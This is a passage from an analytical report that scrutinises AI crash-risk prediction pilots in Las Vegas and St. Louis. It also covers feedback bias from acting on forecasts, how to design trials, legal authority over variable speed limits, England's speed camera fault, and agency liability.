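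The 83% is probably a score on WayCare's own scale rather than a probability. WayCare reported that its system predicted 56% of crashes and incidents, and the road had about five crashes every eight days. If at least 83% of the alarms had been right, the control room would have received only about one alarm every two or three days. In the Florida test on I-95, 17% of WayCare's alarms were right. Nobody appears to have published how many alarms there were in Las Vegas, or how many of them a police car attended.

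The source of the 56% is also unclear. It can't be a share of the 15 crashes in the published "after" period, because 8 out of 15 is 53% and 9 out of 15 is 60%.

### A 17% fall, or three crashes

The partners announced 17% fewer crashes. Wang and colleagues give the counts behind the figure:

| Period in 2018 | Days | Crashes | Crashes per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before (May–July) | 92 | 57 | 0.62 |
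| After (August–September) | 29 | 15 | 0.52 |

At the earlier rate, 29 days would have brought 18 crashes, so the 17% amounts to three crashes. The uncertainty follows from the two counts. The standard error of the logarithm of the rate ratio is

√(1/57 + 1/15) = 0.29

and the 95% interval for the ratio is therefore

0.83 × exp(±1.96 × 0.29), or 0.47 to 1.47.

The data are consistent with anything from 53% fewer crashes to 47% more. Even if the pilot had no effect, a fall this large would happen by chance about three times in ten.

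More days would have narrowed the interval, but the comparison has other faults. It sets May to July against August and September, a different season in which schools reopen and traffic changes, and it includes no comparison road. August and September have 61 days, but the table has only 29, and Wang and colleagues do not explain why. If the system was off on the other 32 days, those days would have been a better comparison than May to July.

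WayCare had an interest in the result and helped to publicise it. *Transportation agencies and Waycare partner to reduce crashes on high-risk roads* (Frost, 2018) describes the 17% figure as the company's announcement. AASHTO Journal's *Predictive Technology Helps Reduce Crashes on I-15 Corridor in Las Vegas* and Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Las Vegas uses artificial intelligence to reduce I-15 crashes* attribute it to a statement by the Regional Transportation Commission. All three articles report the same calculation. Insurance Journal calls it the result of a "yearlong partnership", which could mislead readers because the "after" period lasted 29 days.

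Highway patrol officials also estimated that their response times improved by 12% and that secondary crashes fell by 23%. The 23% figure is very unlikely to come from counting crashes. About 4% of interstate crashes in St. Louis are secondary, and at that share the Las Vegas road would have had fewer than one secondary crash in 29 days. The officials may have calculated the figure from a rule of thumb that Wang and colleagues quote, that the chance of a secondary crash rises by more than 2.5% for every minute a lane is blocked.

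### What a police car does without a prediction

The evidence that the pilot reduced speeds looks much stronger. The commission reported that 91% of drivers who were going over 65 mph slowed to below 65 where the partners had taken preventive measures. Signs alone slowed drivers far less on Virginia's I-95. But the Las Vegas figure reflects drivers' response to police cars, and they would have slowed for one parked at a randomly chosen spot too. It also doesn't show how soon they sped up again.

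A police car can therefore reduce crashes even if the model has no skill at all. The overall effect is roughly

reduction in crashes = share of road and time covered × lift × share of crashes prevented near a car

Suppose one police car is always on the northbound side of the 5.4 miles, affects about half a mile, or a tenth of the road, and prevents 20% of the crashes there. If the police choose the spot at random, the lift is 1 and crashes on the whole road fall by 2%. If a model picks spots where crashes are three times as likely as average, the lift is 3 and crashes fall by 6%. The model accounts for the extra four percentage points, which only a comparison with police cars sent out without its help could measure.

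By the same formula, a 17% reduction seems large. If police attend every alarm, coverage times lift equals recall. With a recall of 56%, police cars would have to prevent 30% of the predicted crashes to cut total crashes by 17%. At the 9% that Wang and colleagues cite for a stationary police car, total crashes would fall by only 5%. At 20%, the effect that Missouri's evaluators took from Nashville, they would fall by 11%. Both reductions are well inside the interval above, so the pilot may have worked about as well as police cars usually do.

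The partners stressed that the pilot needed no additional resources, which means the police cars came from other duties. If the cars would otherwise have been on another freeway, crashes there may have risen. The published figures would not include such a rise because they cover only the pilot road.

### What Nevada did next

The agencies kept working with WayCare. AASHTO Journal's *Nevada DOT Shares Grant for AI-based Traffic Project* reports that they won a federal Road to Zero grant and used the software to choose five elevated "Strategic Traffic Management Sites" on I-15 and US-95. These are probably permanent spots for patrol cars. If so, the agencies were ranking locations by long-run risk, and a list of past crashes might have produced much the same five. They could then use a live risk score only to decide when to send a patrol.

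In June 2021, WayCare announced 18% fewer primary crashes and a 43% fall in the percentage of drivers who were speeding over a year-long programme (Roads & Bridges, *Southern Nevada collaboration leverages predictive AI to reduce speeds, crashes*, 2021). A year is a far better test than 29 days, but this year probably overlapped with the pandemic, when traffic was far from normal. An agency should therefore ask for the crash counts and the trend on similar roads before relying on the 18%.

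### St. Louis: forecasts that nobody used

Missouri's transport department, MoDOT, wanted to use predictions while it rebuilt 8.6 miles of Interstate 270 north of St. Louis. Based on the pilot in Nevada, one of the examples it followed, MoDOT expected to learn of incidents up to ten minutes sooner. It also hoped to reduce crashes by close to the 20% that Tennessee had reported from patrols.

MoDOT's *Predictive Analytics for Traffic Management on I-270 in St. Louis* describes a project that used a Rekor platform to forecast crash risk areas up to 24 hours ahead and to detect incidents that had already happened. Separate software, TrafficVision, monitored the roadside camera feeds.

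The forecasts covered all the interstates around the city. Rekor's algorithm produced from one to about 70 areas for each three-hour period. Operators saw only some of these areas, and the rest stayed hidden so that the developers could see how the algorithm performed with more areas. In October 2023, the best month that WSP checked, 10.9% of the visible areas had a crash.

WSP did not calculate recall, the share of all crashes that the forecasts covered, but its report has enough data to estimate it. In October 2023 the map showed 369 areas. If 10.9% had a crash, that is about 40 crashes. The interstates in the study average 10,535 crashes a year, or roughly 890 in a 31-day month. The forecasts therefore covered between 4% and 5% of crashes, perhaps slightly more if the control room failed to record some. Even if a patrol had gone to every area and prevented every crash there, about 95%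 of crashes would still have happened.

MoDOT acted on none of the forecasts. WSP attributes this to a staff shortage, low initial accuracy and the team's wish to finish its evaluation before approaching the police. MoDOT also did not share the forecasts with the public because it was not confident enough in them.

Crashes on the rebuilt stretch of I-270 fell 24%, from 672 in 2022 to 510 in 2023, although the pilot there sent nobody to predicted locations. WSP sensibly does not attribute the fall to the technology, and mentions the roadworks and the pandemic as other influences. Because this fall was larger than the one in Las Vegas, the simple before-and-after percentage from Nevada is weak evidence that sending patrols to predicted locations reduces crashes.

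### Detection did better

The Rekor platform's incident detection combined data from connected vehicles, Waze, cameras and emergency dispatch. For one month in each quarter, WSP matched Rekor's reports with those in the control room's system and checked which came first. Rekor was first for 41% of incidents in February 2022 and 54% in October 2022. The average over the eight months compared was 46.8%, which WSP rounded down to 45%.

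When Rekor reported an incident first, it was ahead by about ten minutes on average, though the monthly figure ranged from 7 to 16. Over all incidents, the saving was about four and a half minutes, but the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Incident Identification System for Missouri's I-270 Corridor Reduced Incident Response Times* (2026) describes it as ten minutes. Both figures are for the time to detect an incident. WSP expected ambulances and patrol trucks to arrive sooner as a result, but did not measure whether they did.

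Operators found Rekor's platform useful but tiring. Several data feeds often reported the same crash, so staff spent time checking duplicate reports of incidents they had just confirmed. On a scale of 1 to 5, control-room staff gave the platform an average of 3.4 and the camera software 4.3. Managers gave the platform 2.9.

MoDOT's page also confirms that the U.S. Department of Transportation's "86% correct" figure refers to camera alerts, not forecasts. Of TrafficVision's 922 alerts in July 2023, about 40% were for stopped vehicles or objects, 34% for congestion and 23% for slow traffic.

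### The benefit-cost ratio of 12.33

Since MoDOT had not used the forecasts, WSP estimated their value if police patrolled the risk areas. The 2026 federal summary repeats the best result, a benefit-cost ratio of up to 12.33, and states its assumptions that 20% of the areas would have a crash and that police would patrol 30% of the areas. It omits the measured accuracy, which was at most 10.9%. At that accuracy, WSP's ratio is 6.72, and it drops to 1.31 if police can patrol only 5% of the areas.

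Even these lower ratios are too high, because of how WSP calculated the number of crashes that patrols would prevent:

crashes prevented = accuracy × share of areas patrolled × 20% × all interstate crashes

With an accuracy of 10.9%, patrols in 30% of areas and an assumed patrol effect of 20%, the calculation gives 0.109 × 0.30 × 0.20 × 10,535, or 69 crashes a year.

But WSP's accuracy figure is a share of the risk areas, so the formula should multiply it by the number of areas. The total number of crashes should be multiplied only by recall, which was less than 5%. At October's pace, the map would show about 4,345 areas a year, and the same patrols would then prevent about 28 crashes.

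An example in WSP's own report also suggests that the formula overestimates the number of crashes prevented. With 15 predicted areas a day, police visit about five, and at 20% accuracy one of those five would otherwise have had a crash. Preventing a fifth of such crashes would mean 73 fewer a year, but the formula gives 126.

The table shows WSP's ratios beside rough corrected ones, which reduce the benefits in proportion and leave the costs as they are.

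| Share of areas with a crash | 30% patrolled: WSP | 30% patrolled: corrected | 5% patrolled: WSP | 5% patrolled: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.08 | 1.3 | 0.60 | 0.2 |
| 10.9% (measured) | 6.72 | 2.8 | 1.31 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 12.33 | 5.1 | 2.40 | 1.0 |

The corrected ratios would be about a quarter higher with 15 areas a day instead of October's 12, but the project would still lose money at the measured accuracy if patrols covered only 5% of the areas. WSP recommends ensuring that police can cover at least 10%, but by the corrected figures, 10% coverage would only about break even.

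The assumed 20% effect of a patrol is the other weak point. WSP takes that figure from Nashville, where police patrolled areas with a history of many crashes. If that result holds in St. Louis, MoDOT could achieve it by sending police to the places with the worst crash records, without paying for forecasts. The Rekor platform costs $573,000 a year, which would pay for nearly 4,800 hours of a patrol car at WSP's rate of $120 an hour.

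WSP estimated the benefit of faster incident detection without relying on the forecasts or patrols. It multiplied the 45% of incidents that Rekor reported first by the ten minutes saved, by a 2.8% lower chance of a secondary crash per minute, and by the 4.2% of crashes that are secondary. By this estimate, faster detection would prevent 0.53% of all crashes, or about 56 a year. WSP gives a benefit-cost ratio of about 6 for detection and the camera software together. This estimate is also a projection, since nobody counted the secondary crashes that earlier detection prevented, but the 45% and the ten minutes were measured.

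WSP then added the two sets of benefits, giving a combined ratio of 16.81. TEAM Conference's *I-270 Predictive Layered Operation Initiatives* (2025) still showed a projected reduction of up to 182 crashes a year, with 126 from the forecasts at 20% accuracy and 56 from detection.

### Waiting near the next crash

MoDOT originally planned to use the forecasts mainly to position its emergency response trucks, since trucks that are already nearby can clear the road sooner even if they don't prevent any crashes. Some of the truck crews told WSP that they would like to patrol the risk areas.

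WSP's figures allow a rough estimate of what a waiting truck is worth. The lower of its two estimates for a property-damage crash on an urban interstate is 215 vehicle-hours of delay, or about $7,300. A minor crash on I-270 takes 48 minutes to clear on average. If a waiting truck saves ten of those minutes, and delay falls in proportion, it saves about $1,500. In an area with a 10.9% chance of a crash in the next hour, an hour of waiting is then worth about $167. That is more than the $120 WSP allows for an hour of a police car, and a truck already on shift may cost less.

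With the older three-hour forecasts, having a crew wait in a predicted area cost more than it was worth. At best, 5.4% of the predicted areas had a crash, so a three-hour wait was worth about $83 and cost $360. Shortening the forecast window mattered at least as much as improving the model, because a crew can't usefully wait that long.

The benefit of moving a truck also depends on where it would otherwise have been, and crews already know which interchanges are prone to crashes. Suppose a truck would normally wait at an interchange with a 7% chance of a crash in the same hour. Moving it to the predicted area would raise its chance of being near a crash by about 4 percentage points, worth roughly $60 an hour, and drivers near the interchange would wait longer for help. Missouri may be able to replace the invented 7% with a real figure. MoDOT's *Our Safety Commitments* describes a separate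 crash-prediction study that uses the recorded locations of highway patrol vehicles. Matching such records with crashes would show how often crashes happen near the usual waiting places.

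## Finding out whether acting on predictions prevents crashes

WSP could check Missouri's forecasts against later crashes because nobody had acted on them. Once an agency acts on its forecasts, this check becomes unreliable because each prevented crash appears in the records as a false alarm.

### When success looks like error

On a hypothetical stretch of freeway, heavy rain raises the chance of a crash to 1% per time window, so 10,000 rainy windows would bring about 100 crashes without intervention. The agency lowers the speed limit whenever the estimated risk is above 0.8%, so it acts in all of them. If the lower limit prevents 40% of the crashes, an optimistic figure chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, the agency records 60 crashes after 10,000 alarms. Precision, the share of alarms followed by a crash, falls from 1% to 0.6%, and the 40 prevented crashes count as false alarms.

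If the developers retrain the model on these records alone, it will estimate the risk in rain at 0.6%. That is below the threshold, so the signs will stay at the normal limit the next time it rains, and the 100 crashes will return. The next retraining will raise the estimate back to 1%, and the signs will lower the limit again.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, studied this problem mainly for medical risk scores. If doctors take high-risk patients off a dangerous drug, a new score fitted to those patients will underestimate the drug's danger. They proved that repeated retraining can swing between two values indefinitely, as in the rain example, or settle at a score that predicts its own effect. They also showed that a better model can appear to perform worse than the one it replaces, so managers may reject an improvement.

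A stable score is not necessarily good either. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. A score of 30% leads to a mild treatment, which leaves the risk at 30%. The score is accurate and stable, but the patient gets less treatment than their 50% untreated risk would justify.

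Ohio plans to retrain its model every day on stored live data. Because the archive also includes years when nobody acted, the model's scores would probably drift slowly instead of swinging, which is harder to notice. With three years of untreated records at 1% and equal amounts of rain each year, the estimate in the example would fall to 0.9% after one year of lower speed limits and reach the 0.8% threshold after three.

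The error from feedback can't be larger than the effect of the action. If the lower speed limit prevented only 5% of crashes, the model would estimate the risk at 0.95% instead of 1%, which is trivial compared with its other errors. Feedback is therefore a serious problem only if the programme prevents a large share of crashes.

Patrols can also cause an error in the opposite direction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes self-negating loops, where people prevent the predicted outcome, from self-fulfilling ones. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) describes a self-fulfilling loop in which police find more crime in the neighbourhoods where an algorithm sends them, and their reports then raise those neighbourhoods' scores. Similarly, a patrol crew waiting at an interchange may log minor collisions that drivers would not have reported. Counting only injury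 crashes would reduce this error, since police usually learn of those anyway.

A drop in accuracy after launch may be a sign of benefit, as *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) notes, but it may also mean that traffic has changed and the model is out of date.

### What to log, and what to leave untreated

Hegemier and colleagues write that Ohio will record the time and place of each action, keep collecting speeds, crashes and risk scores, and compare treated with untreated locations. To make that comparison useful, the log should add these to the scores and decisions recommended earlier for automatic signs:

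- when the action started and ended, and which stretch of road it covered;
- every alarm that nobody acted on, with the reason;
- anything else already under way, such as a police car at the scene.

Even with perfect records, treated and untreated places won't be comparable, because operators will act where the risk is highest. If the action cuts the chance of a crash from 1% to 0.8% in treated places, while untreated places have a 0.2% chance, a direct comparison would make the action appear to quadruple the risk.

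Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose training the next model on a hold-out set, a randomly chosen group of cases in which nobody acts on the score. They warn against using cases that happened to go untreated instead. On a highway, operators may skip alarms that look harmless on camera, so data from the skipped alarms would make the road seem safer than it is.

A highway agency could calculate every score but hide a random tenth of the alarms from operators and signs. In the rain example, this would lead to about four extra crashes per 10,000 windows. The 1,000 hidden windows would contain about ten crashes, and a count that small typically varies by about a third by chance, so one road would give only a rough estimate. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the total harm need grow no faster than the two-thirds power of the population, so a network with eight times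 as many windows would have only about four times the harm.

*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (2013) proposes adding small random noise to each prediction and measuring whether later predictions change. Near an alarm threshold of 0.9, this noise would switch some alarms on and others off by chance. Comparing crashes in the two groups would show whether acting on the alarm prevents crashes near the threshold, where an agency is least sure that acting is worthwhile.

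### Why bad sites improve by themselves

The evaluation of Oregon's Highway 217 had to allow for crashes falling back towards normal after bad years. The fall can be large. If 100 stretches of road are equally dangerous and average 10 crashes a year each, the ten with the most crashes in a given year will average about 16 by chance. The following year those ten will average about 10, a fall of more than a third, even if nobody does anything.

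This is regression to the mean, and it affects prediction products whose scores rely on crash history, because they select places that have just had unusually many crashes. According to FHWA's *Highway Safety Improvement Program (HSIP) Evaluation Guide* (2017), only a truly random choice of sites ensures there is no selection bias. When agencies can't choose sites at random, they have three main ways to estimate what would have happened without the treatment.

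**Comparison roads** account for changes that affect every road, such as a wet winter or a recession. In one of FHWA's examples, crashes at 25 junctions with new warning flashers fell from 100 to 75, while crashes at 25 similar junctions without them fell from 84 to 80. The expected number at the treated junctions without flashers was therefore about 95, so the reduction is 21% instead of 25%. Comparison roads don't remove regression to the mean unless they had equally bad records beforehand. They must also be unaffected by the treatment, which rules out the stretch just upstream if lower speed limits may move crashes there.

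**Empirical Bayes estimates**, as used in the Oregon study, deal with regression to the mean directly. FHWA works through a rural junction that had 18 crashes in three years, when similar junctions would have had 3.56. The weight on the similar junctions is

1 / (1 + 0.24 × 3.56) = 0.54

where 0.24 measures how much similar sites differ from one another. The estimate of the junction's true level is then 0.54 × 3.56 + 0.46 × 18, or about 10.2 crashes. After adjusting for traffic, general trends and a shorter "after" period of two years, FHWA expects 12.6 crashes without the new turning lanes. The junction had 10.

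FHWA's spreadsheet converts this into a crash modification factor of 0.51, or 49% fewer crashes. This figure is wrong because the spreadsheet's variance formula squares the expected count, which the standard formula does not. The standard formula gives a factor of about 0.76 with a standard error of nearly 0.3, so this one junction provides very little evidence. An agency that copied the spreadsheet would overstate its crash reductions.

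Newcastle University's *Road Safety Enforcement review* (2025) used empirical Bayes to evaluate mobile speed cameras in North Yorkshire and York, and still found 36% fewer casualties after allowing for regression to the mean and the general trend.

**Interrupted time series** compare a road with its own earlier trend, as in the three-state study of variable speed limits. They need a clear start date, which a system hardly has if its model changes every day and its operators gradually learn to trust it.

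*Analytic choices in road safety evaluation*, a re-examination of Norwegian studies, found that the choice of evaluation method, and even of comparison group, can greatly change the result. An agency should therefore choose its method and comparison roads before it sees the crash counts.

### Switching the system on and off

Software-controlled actions are easier to evaluate than new turning lanes because an agency can switch them off again. It can toss a coin each fortnight to decide which of the two weeks will have the system on. During the "off" weeks the model still runs and logs the alarms it would have raised, but no operator or driver sees them. The "on" and "off" weeks then have similar weather, traffic and roadworks, and regression to the mean affects them equally.

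Minnesota carried out a simpler version in 2000. Some members of the public doubted that the ramp meters around Minneapolis and St. Paul were useful, and the legislature ordered the transport department to turn them off for a study. About 430 meters were off for nearly eight weeks. Cambridge Systematics' *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2001) reports that peak-period crashes on the metered freeways rose from 261 with the meters on to 476 in a period of equal length with them off.

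Crashes rose 82% after the ramp meters were turned off, but the shutdown was in late autumn, when days are shorter and the weather is worse. Based on earlier years, the evaluators expected 377 crashes in that period with the meters on, so the rise due to the shutdown was 26%. Chance variation in the two observed crash counts alone puts that rise between about 9% and 47%, and the seasonal correction adds further uncertainty. Alternating weeks with the meters on and off would have made most of that correction unnecessary.

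Day-long testing periods would balance the weather even better than week-long ones, but some effects last more than a day. Commuters who saw a police car on Monday may still drive more slowly on Tuesday. The Minnesota evaluators left out the first week of traffic data after the ramp-meter shutdown because drivers were still changing their routes and departure times. Week-long periods are therefore safer for testing patrols and ramp meters, while single days may be enough for sign messages.

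### How long a trial takes

The Las Vegas pilot reported 17% fewer crashes on a road that had been averaging 0.62 a day. The number of crashes needed to detect such a fall is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 1/r) / (ln r)²

where n is the number of crashes with the system off, and r is the crash rate with the system on divided by the rate with it off. The 1.96 keeps the risk of declaring an effect that doesn't exist at 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning that if the fall is real, four trials in five will detect it. With r = 0.83,

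n = 7.84 × 2.205 / 0.0347 = 498

At 0.62 crashes a day, testing whether the system prevents crashes takes about 800 days with it off and another 800 with it on. The pilot ran for 92 days with the system off and 29 with it on.

The table applies the formula to other effects, assuming that every corridor has the Las Vegas crash rate.

| True fall in crashes | Crashes needed with system off | Days off (and on), one corridor | Days off (and on), ten corridors |
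|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 150 | 240 | 24 |
| 17% | 500 | 800 | 80 |
| 10% | 1,500 | 2,400 | 240 |
| 5% | 6,100 | 9,900 | 990 |

A study on the Las Vegas road alone would need 27 years with the system off and another 27 with it on to prove the 5% fall in crashes estimated earlier for ordinary police cars.

Pooling corridors is the easiest way to shorten a trial. A trial on five roads like the one in Las Vegas could detect a 17% fall in crashes after about 320 days, with the system on for half of them, and would cover most of a year's weather. The pooled result is an average, so it may hide a corridor where the system does nothing. Trials can also be shorter on busy roads. The stretch of I-95 that Florida tested has about seven crashes a day and would reach 500 in about ten weeks.

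Counting only crashes in windows where the model raised an alarm, or would have raised one, shortens a trial further. In the earlier example of lower limits on I-95, total crashes fall by about 4%, and detecting that takes about 11,000 crashes with the system off. A quarter of the crashes there occur in alarm windows, and the agency would need only about 650 of those, which corresponds to about 2,600 crashes in total. The trial would then take one year with the system off and one with it on, instead of more than four of each. The agency should still report total crashes, in case lowering the limits moves some of them outside the alarm windows.

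These figures are minimums, because crashes cluster on wet days and in queues, so real counts vary more than the formula assumes. A comparison road adds further chance variation. With a comparison road of equal size, a before-and-after trial would need about 950 crashes beforehand on each road, instead of 500, to detect the 17% fall.

FHWA's sample-size table is also too optimistic for planning. It lists 279 crashes in each period, on both the treated and the comparison roads, as enough to detect a 20% fall. But with that number, a true 20% fall would be statistically significant only about half the time. By the same method, a study would need about 610 crashes in each period on each group of roads to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall.

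### Measures that give faster answers

Hard braking and large speed differences between vehicles are far more common than crashes, so a study can detect a change in them much sooner. If a road had 100 hard-braking events for every crash, 500 would occur in about eight days at the Las Vegas crash rate. Collecting 500 independent observations would take longer, because one queue can produce dozens of events that amount to a single observation.

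*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues that crash records are too sparse to learn from on their own, and that developers should add near misses and simulated "what-if" crashes. Simulated crashes could help train a model, but like the Orlando simulations, they can't show how real drivers respond to a sign.

Substitute measures can improve without any change in crashes, or get worse while crashes fall. Drivers who suddenly notice a police car may brake hard, which would make a useful patrol look harmful if hard braking is the measure. Ohio's score has the same problem because hard braking is one of its inputs. As in the Orlando simulations, the score could also fall without any change in crashes.

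In Minnesota, speed variation and crashes both rose when the ramp meters were off. On one corridor, the typical range of speeds widened from 8.9 mph either side of the average to 16.3 mph. This link is encouraging, but FHWA still holds that measures such as speed variation do not replace crash counts.

They are more useful for ruling out an action, as in the signs-off speed test suggested earlier. If the signs change and speeds don't, the agency can stop after a few weeks. If speeds improve, it has a reason to pay for the longer trial.

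### Is it right to withhold a warning?

The objection to "off" weeks is that the control room would have a warning about a dangerous stretch of road and deliberately do nothing, and the drivers there would not have agreed to take part. Tennessee decided against switching off any part of its I-24 system for this reason.

If the Las Vegas system really prevented 17% of crashes, about 85 preventable crashes would happen during 800 days without it. With the mix of crashes assumed earlier for a busy freeway, about 21 of them would injure somebody, and there would be an even chance of a fatal one. Pooling corridors would shorten the trial without changing the expected number of these crashes.

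The reason to run a trial is that nobody knows whether the warnings help. Texas displayed death tolls for years to make drivers more careful, and crashes increased. If a warning distracts drivers, they are safer in the weeks when it is switched off. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues concede that a hold-out set "appears ethically tenuous", but argue that the alternatives are often worse, because without one an inaccurate score affects everybody instead of a small group.

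A trial is easier to justify when an action is based only on a high risk score than when drivers are heading towards a known hazard. Withholding a message about reported ice or a measured queue would be wrong. Patrols are the easiest action to test, because there are never enough cars to cover every alarm. If two zones have similar scores and only one car is available, the police can choose between them by coin toss without reducing the number of patrols.

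An agency can also limit the harm by announcing the trial, having somebody outside the project review the crash counts at fixed dates, and deciding beforehand what result would end the trial early. Minnesota's shutdown was public from the start, and committees representing the public and technical experts oversaw the study. According to the ITS Joint Program Office, the federal office for transport technology, most drivers thought traffic got worse without the meters, and 80% supported switching them back on.

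## Authority, liability and regulation

An agency needs the legal power to change speed limits before it can lower them in response to a high crash-risk score, even in a trial. American states grant that power on different grounds, some of which suit a crash-risk score better than others.

### Who may change a limit

In the mid-2000s, Florida planned variable speed limits for nine miles of I-4 in Orlando. According to FHWA's *Implementing Variable Speed Limits*, the law at the time allowed the state's transport department, FDOT, to change a limit only if an engineering and traffic investigation showed that the existing one was higher or lower than was reasonable or safe. FDOT could not complete an investigation during a rainstorm, so it carried out one in advance to work out safe speeds for different kinds of weather and traffic. Operators could then lower the limit once they had confirmed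 that one of those conditions existed.

FDOT could lower speed limits for safety but not to manage traffic. For example, it could slow drivers approaching a queue, but not just to hold traffic back until the queue cleared.

FDOT's plan listed five triggers for changing the speed limit: incidents and work zones, everyday congestion, congestion at work zones, extreme weather, and other unusual traffic events. An operator can check all of these with a camera or a weather reading. Under the plan, if visibility fell to between a quarter and half a mile, for example, the limit would drop in the affected area and at three signs upstream.

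A crash-risk score is not on the list, and operators can't check it in the same way. To add it, FDOT would have needed to show that the normal limit was unsafe whenever the score was high. In Florida's later test on I-95, a crash followed 17.5% of afternoon alarms, compared with 13% of all afternoon windows. That is weak evidence that the normal limit is unsafe only during alarms. Operators could more easily use the score to decide which stretch to check first, then lower the limit if they find rain or a queue, which the investigation already covers.

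Ohio's law allows variable limits for broader reasons but on fewer roads. As it stood when the state had its three variable-limit corridors, section 4511.21 of the Ohio Revised Code let the transport director vary limits for the safe and orderly movement of traffic. The director could consider the time of day, weather, incidents and other factors that affect the safe speed. "Orderly" seems to cover traffic management, and "other factors" could include a risk score if the director's criteria include one.

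But the section covers only I-670, I-275, part of I-90 and up to two other highways. ODOT could have chosen I-70 at Etna as one of those two, but the statewide strategy that NTSB recommended after the crash would probably need a change in the law.

An agency without these powers can still post advisory speeds, as Oregon did on Highway 217, though drivers obey them less.

### When signs and cameras disagree

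To enforce a variable limit, the police must prove what the sign showed when a driver passed it. In England, a fault in the link between signs and cameras made this impossible in thousands of cases.

National Highways, the government-owned company that runs England's motorways and major A roads, disclosed on 15 December 2025 that cameras had wrongly recorded some drivers as speeding after a variable limit had changed. In *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* (2025), it attributes the errors to a slight delay between the cameras and the variable signs. It counted about 2,650 wrong activations since 2021, out of more than 6 million. *Camera Says Yes, Computer Says No!*, by the law firm Irwin Mitchell, gives an example in which the sign changes from 40 to 50 mph and a driver speeds up to 50, but the camera is still applying the 40 limit.

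The company's figures imply an error rate of about 0.04%. The rate is presumably this low partly because most activations happen while the limit is steady, and cameras can make this mistake only in the seconds after a limit changes. If a risk model made the signs change twice as often, the number of errors would roughly double, even if the total number of activations hardly changed.

The fault also let drivers who really had been speeding escape, because nobody could rely on the cameras' evidence. In *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, a statement to Parliament the next day, the minister, Lightwood, reported that police chiefs had told the affected forces to cancel the prosecutions in progress, whether or not the fault had affected the individual case. Irwin Mitchell puts the number of cancelled speed awareness courses at more than 36,000, or about 14 for every wrong activation.

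#### How the official account held up

The press release announced that National Highways was implementing a fix, including a data check to prevent further wrong prosecutions. *Speed camera go-slow continues* (Ames, 2026), a blog that is very critical of the company, reported that the fix was still not in place in October 2026. In November, the roads minister told Parliament that testing had uncovered a possible further fault from the same 2019 upgrade, according to *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence* (Ames, 2026). The Home Office had decided to revoke the cameras' type approval, the official certificate that lets police use a device as evidence. *154 speed cameras deactivated as drivers are wrongly fined* (Jervis, 2026) describes the cameras as effectively unusable for catching speeding drivers.

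National Highways also wrote that enforcement remained in place, which was true of mobile cameras, patrols and average-speed cameras. But two months earlier, on 17 October, it had told its supplier to stop sending variable-speed data to the police. Lightwood said ministers had not wanted to undermine confidence in enforcement, and perhaps change how people drove, before a solution was ready. That worry was reasonable, but it meant drivers learned of the fault later than they could have.

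A review by Tracey Westall, which Ames quotes, found that National Highways first learned of an issue in January 2025. The company told the government in September, after a driver had challenged a speeding case on the M5. Westall identified ten missed opportunities and criticised the company for making little use of data, assuming the wrong cause and scale, and not listening to some of the people involved. The Department for Transport says Westall is one of its non-executive directors, so the review was not fully independent of government.

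#### What a risk-triggered system should do differently

The fault harmed drivers when the limit rose and the camera kept enforcing the old one. A lag is necessary when the limit falls, because a driver who passes a sign just before it changes from 60 to 40 mph may travel half a mile, or 30 seconds at 60 mph, before seeing the new limit. Enforcing the higher of the old and new limits for a fixed period after each change would cover both cases. Some speeding drivers would escape penalties during that period, but that is a much smaller problem than cancelling 36,000 courses.

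The camera also needs to receive the limit that the sign confirms it is displaying, which may differ from the one the software requested, as it did during faults on Virginia's I-95. Where the two differ, enforcement should stop until the fault is repaired.

An agency can detect such errors by comparing the sign and camera logs every day to find activations based on a limit the sign was not showing. This check would probably have found the English fault years before a driver did.

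The agency that runs the signs may not control enforcement. In England, only the police examine the evidence and decide whether to prosecute, according to the government's guidance page *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly*. National Highways, the road company, still has to help correct mistakes. A minister told the House of Lords that wrongly fined drivers get refunds and have the points removed from their licences, and that those who had other costs, for instance from losing a licence, can take their evidence to National Highways (debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament, 2026).

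### Ignored warnings and false ones

Suppose a model flags a stretch of road, the operator does nothing, and somebody dies there 20 minutes later. Could the family sue?

In many US states, a road agency can be liable for a dangerous condition if it had "notice", meaning that it knew or should have known of the condition, and had a reasonable time to fix it or warn drivers. A plaintiff would argue that a crash-risk alarm gave notice. The agency would answer that notice concerns a particular hazard, such as a broken signal or reported ice, while a risk score is only an estimate. The agency's argument seems stronger, because in Ohio roughly 9,000 high-risk segment-hours pass for each one with a crash.

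It weakens if the software also shows why the score is high. If the screen lists ice as the main factor, the operator has been told about a hazard that drivers may not be able to see.

A plaintiff must usually also prove causation by showing that the crash would more likely than not have been avoided if the agency had acted. If lowering the speed limit prevents 15% of crashes, the statistics alone imply a 15% chance that it would have prevented this one, well short of half. Evidence about the particular crash could raise that chance. At Etna, for example, the NTSB argued that lower limits could have slowed the truck because it was keeping pace with surrounding traffic.

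The same reasoning applies when an agency acts on a false warning. If a message raises crashes by 4.5%, as Hall and Madsen estimated for death-toll messages in Texas, it causes only about one in 23 of the crashes that happen while it is displayed, so a plaintiff would struggle to prove that it caused a particular crash. It is much easier to prove that a wrong red X steered a car into a stopped vehicle, which is another reason to have a person check lane closures.

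#### Policy choices and mistakes in carrying them out

Many states protect an agency's policy decisions from lawsuits but not its mistakes in carrying them out. In *Department of Transportation v. Neilson* (1982), for example, the Florida Supreme Court treated whether to install traffic signals as a planning decision, for which the state was immune. But in *City of St. Petersburg v. Collom* (1982), which followed drownings in a storm drainage system, the court held that a government that creates a danger and knows about it must warn or protect people if they can't readily see it.

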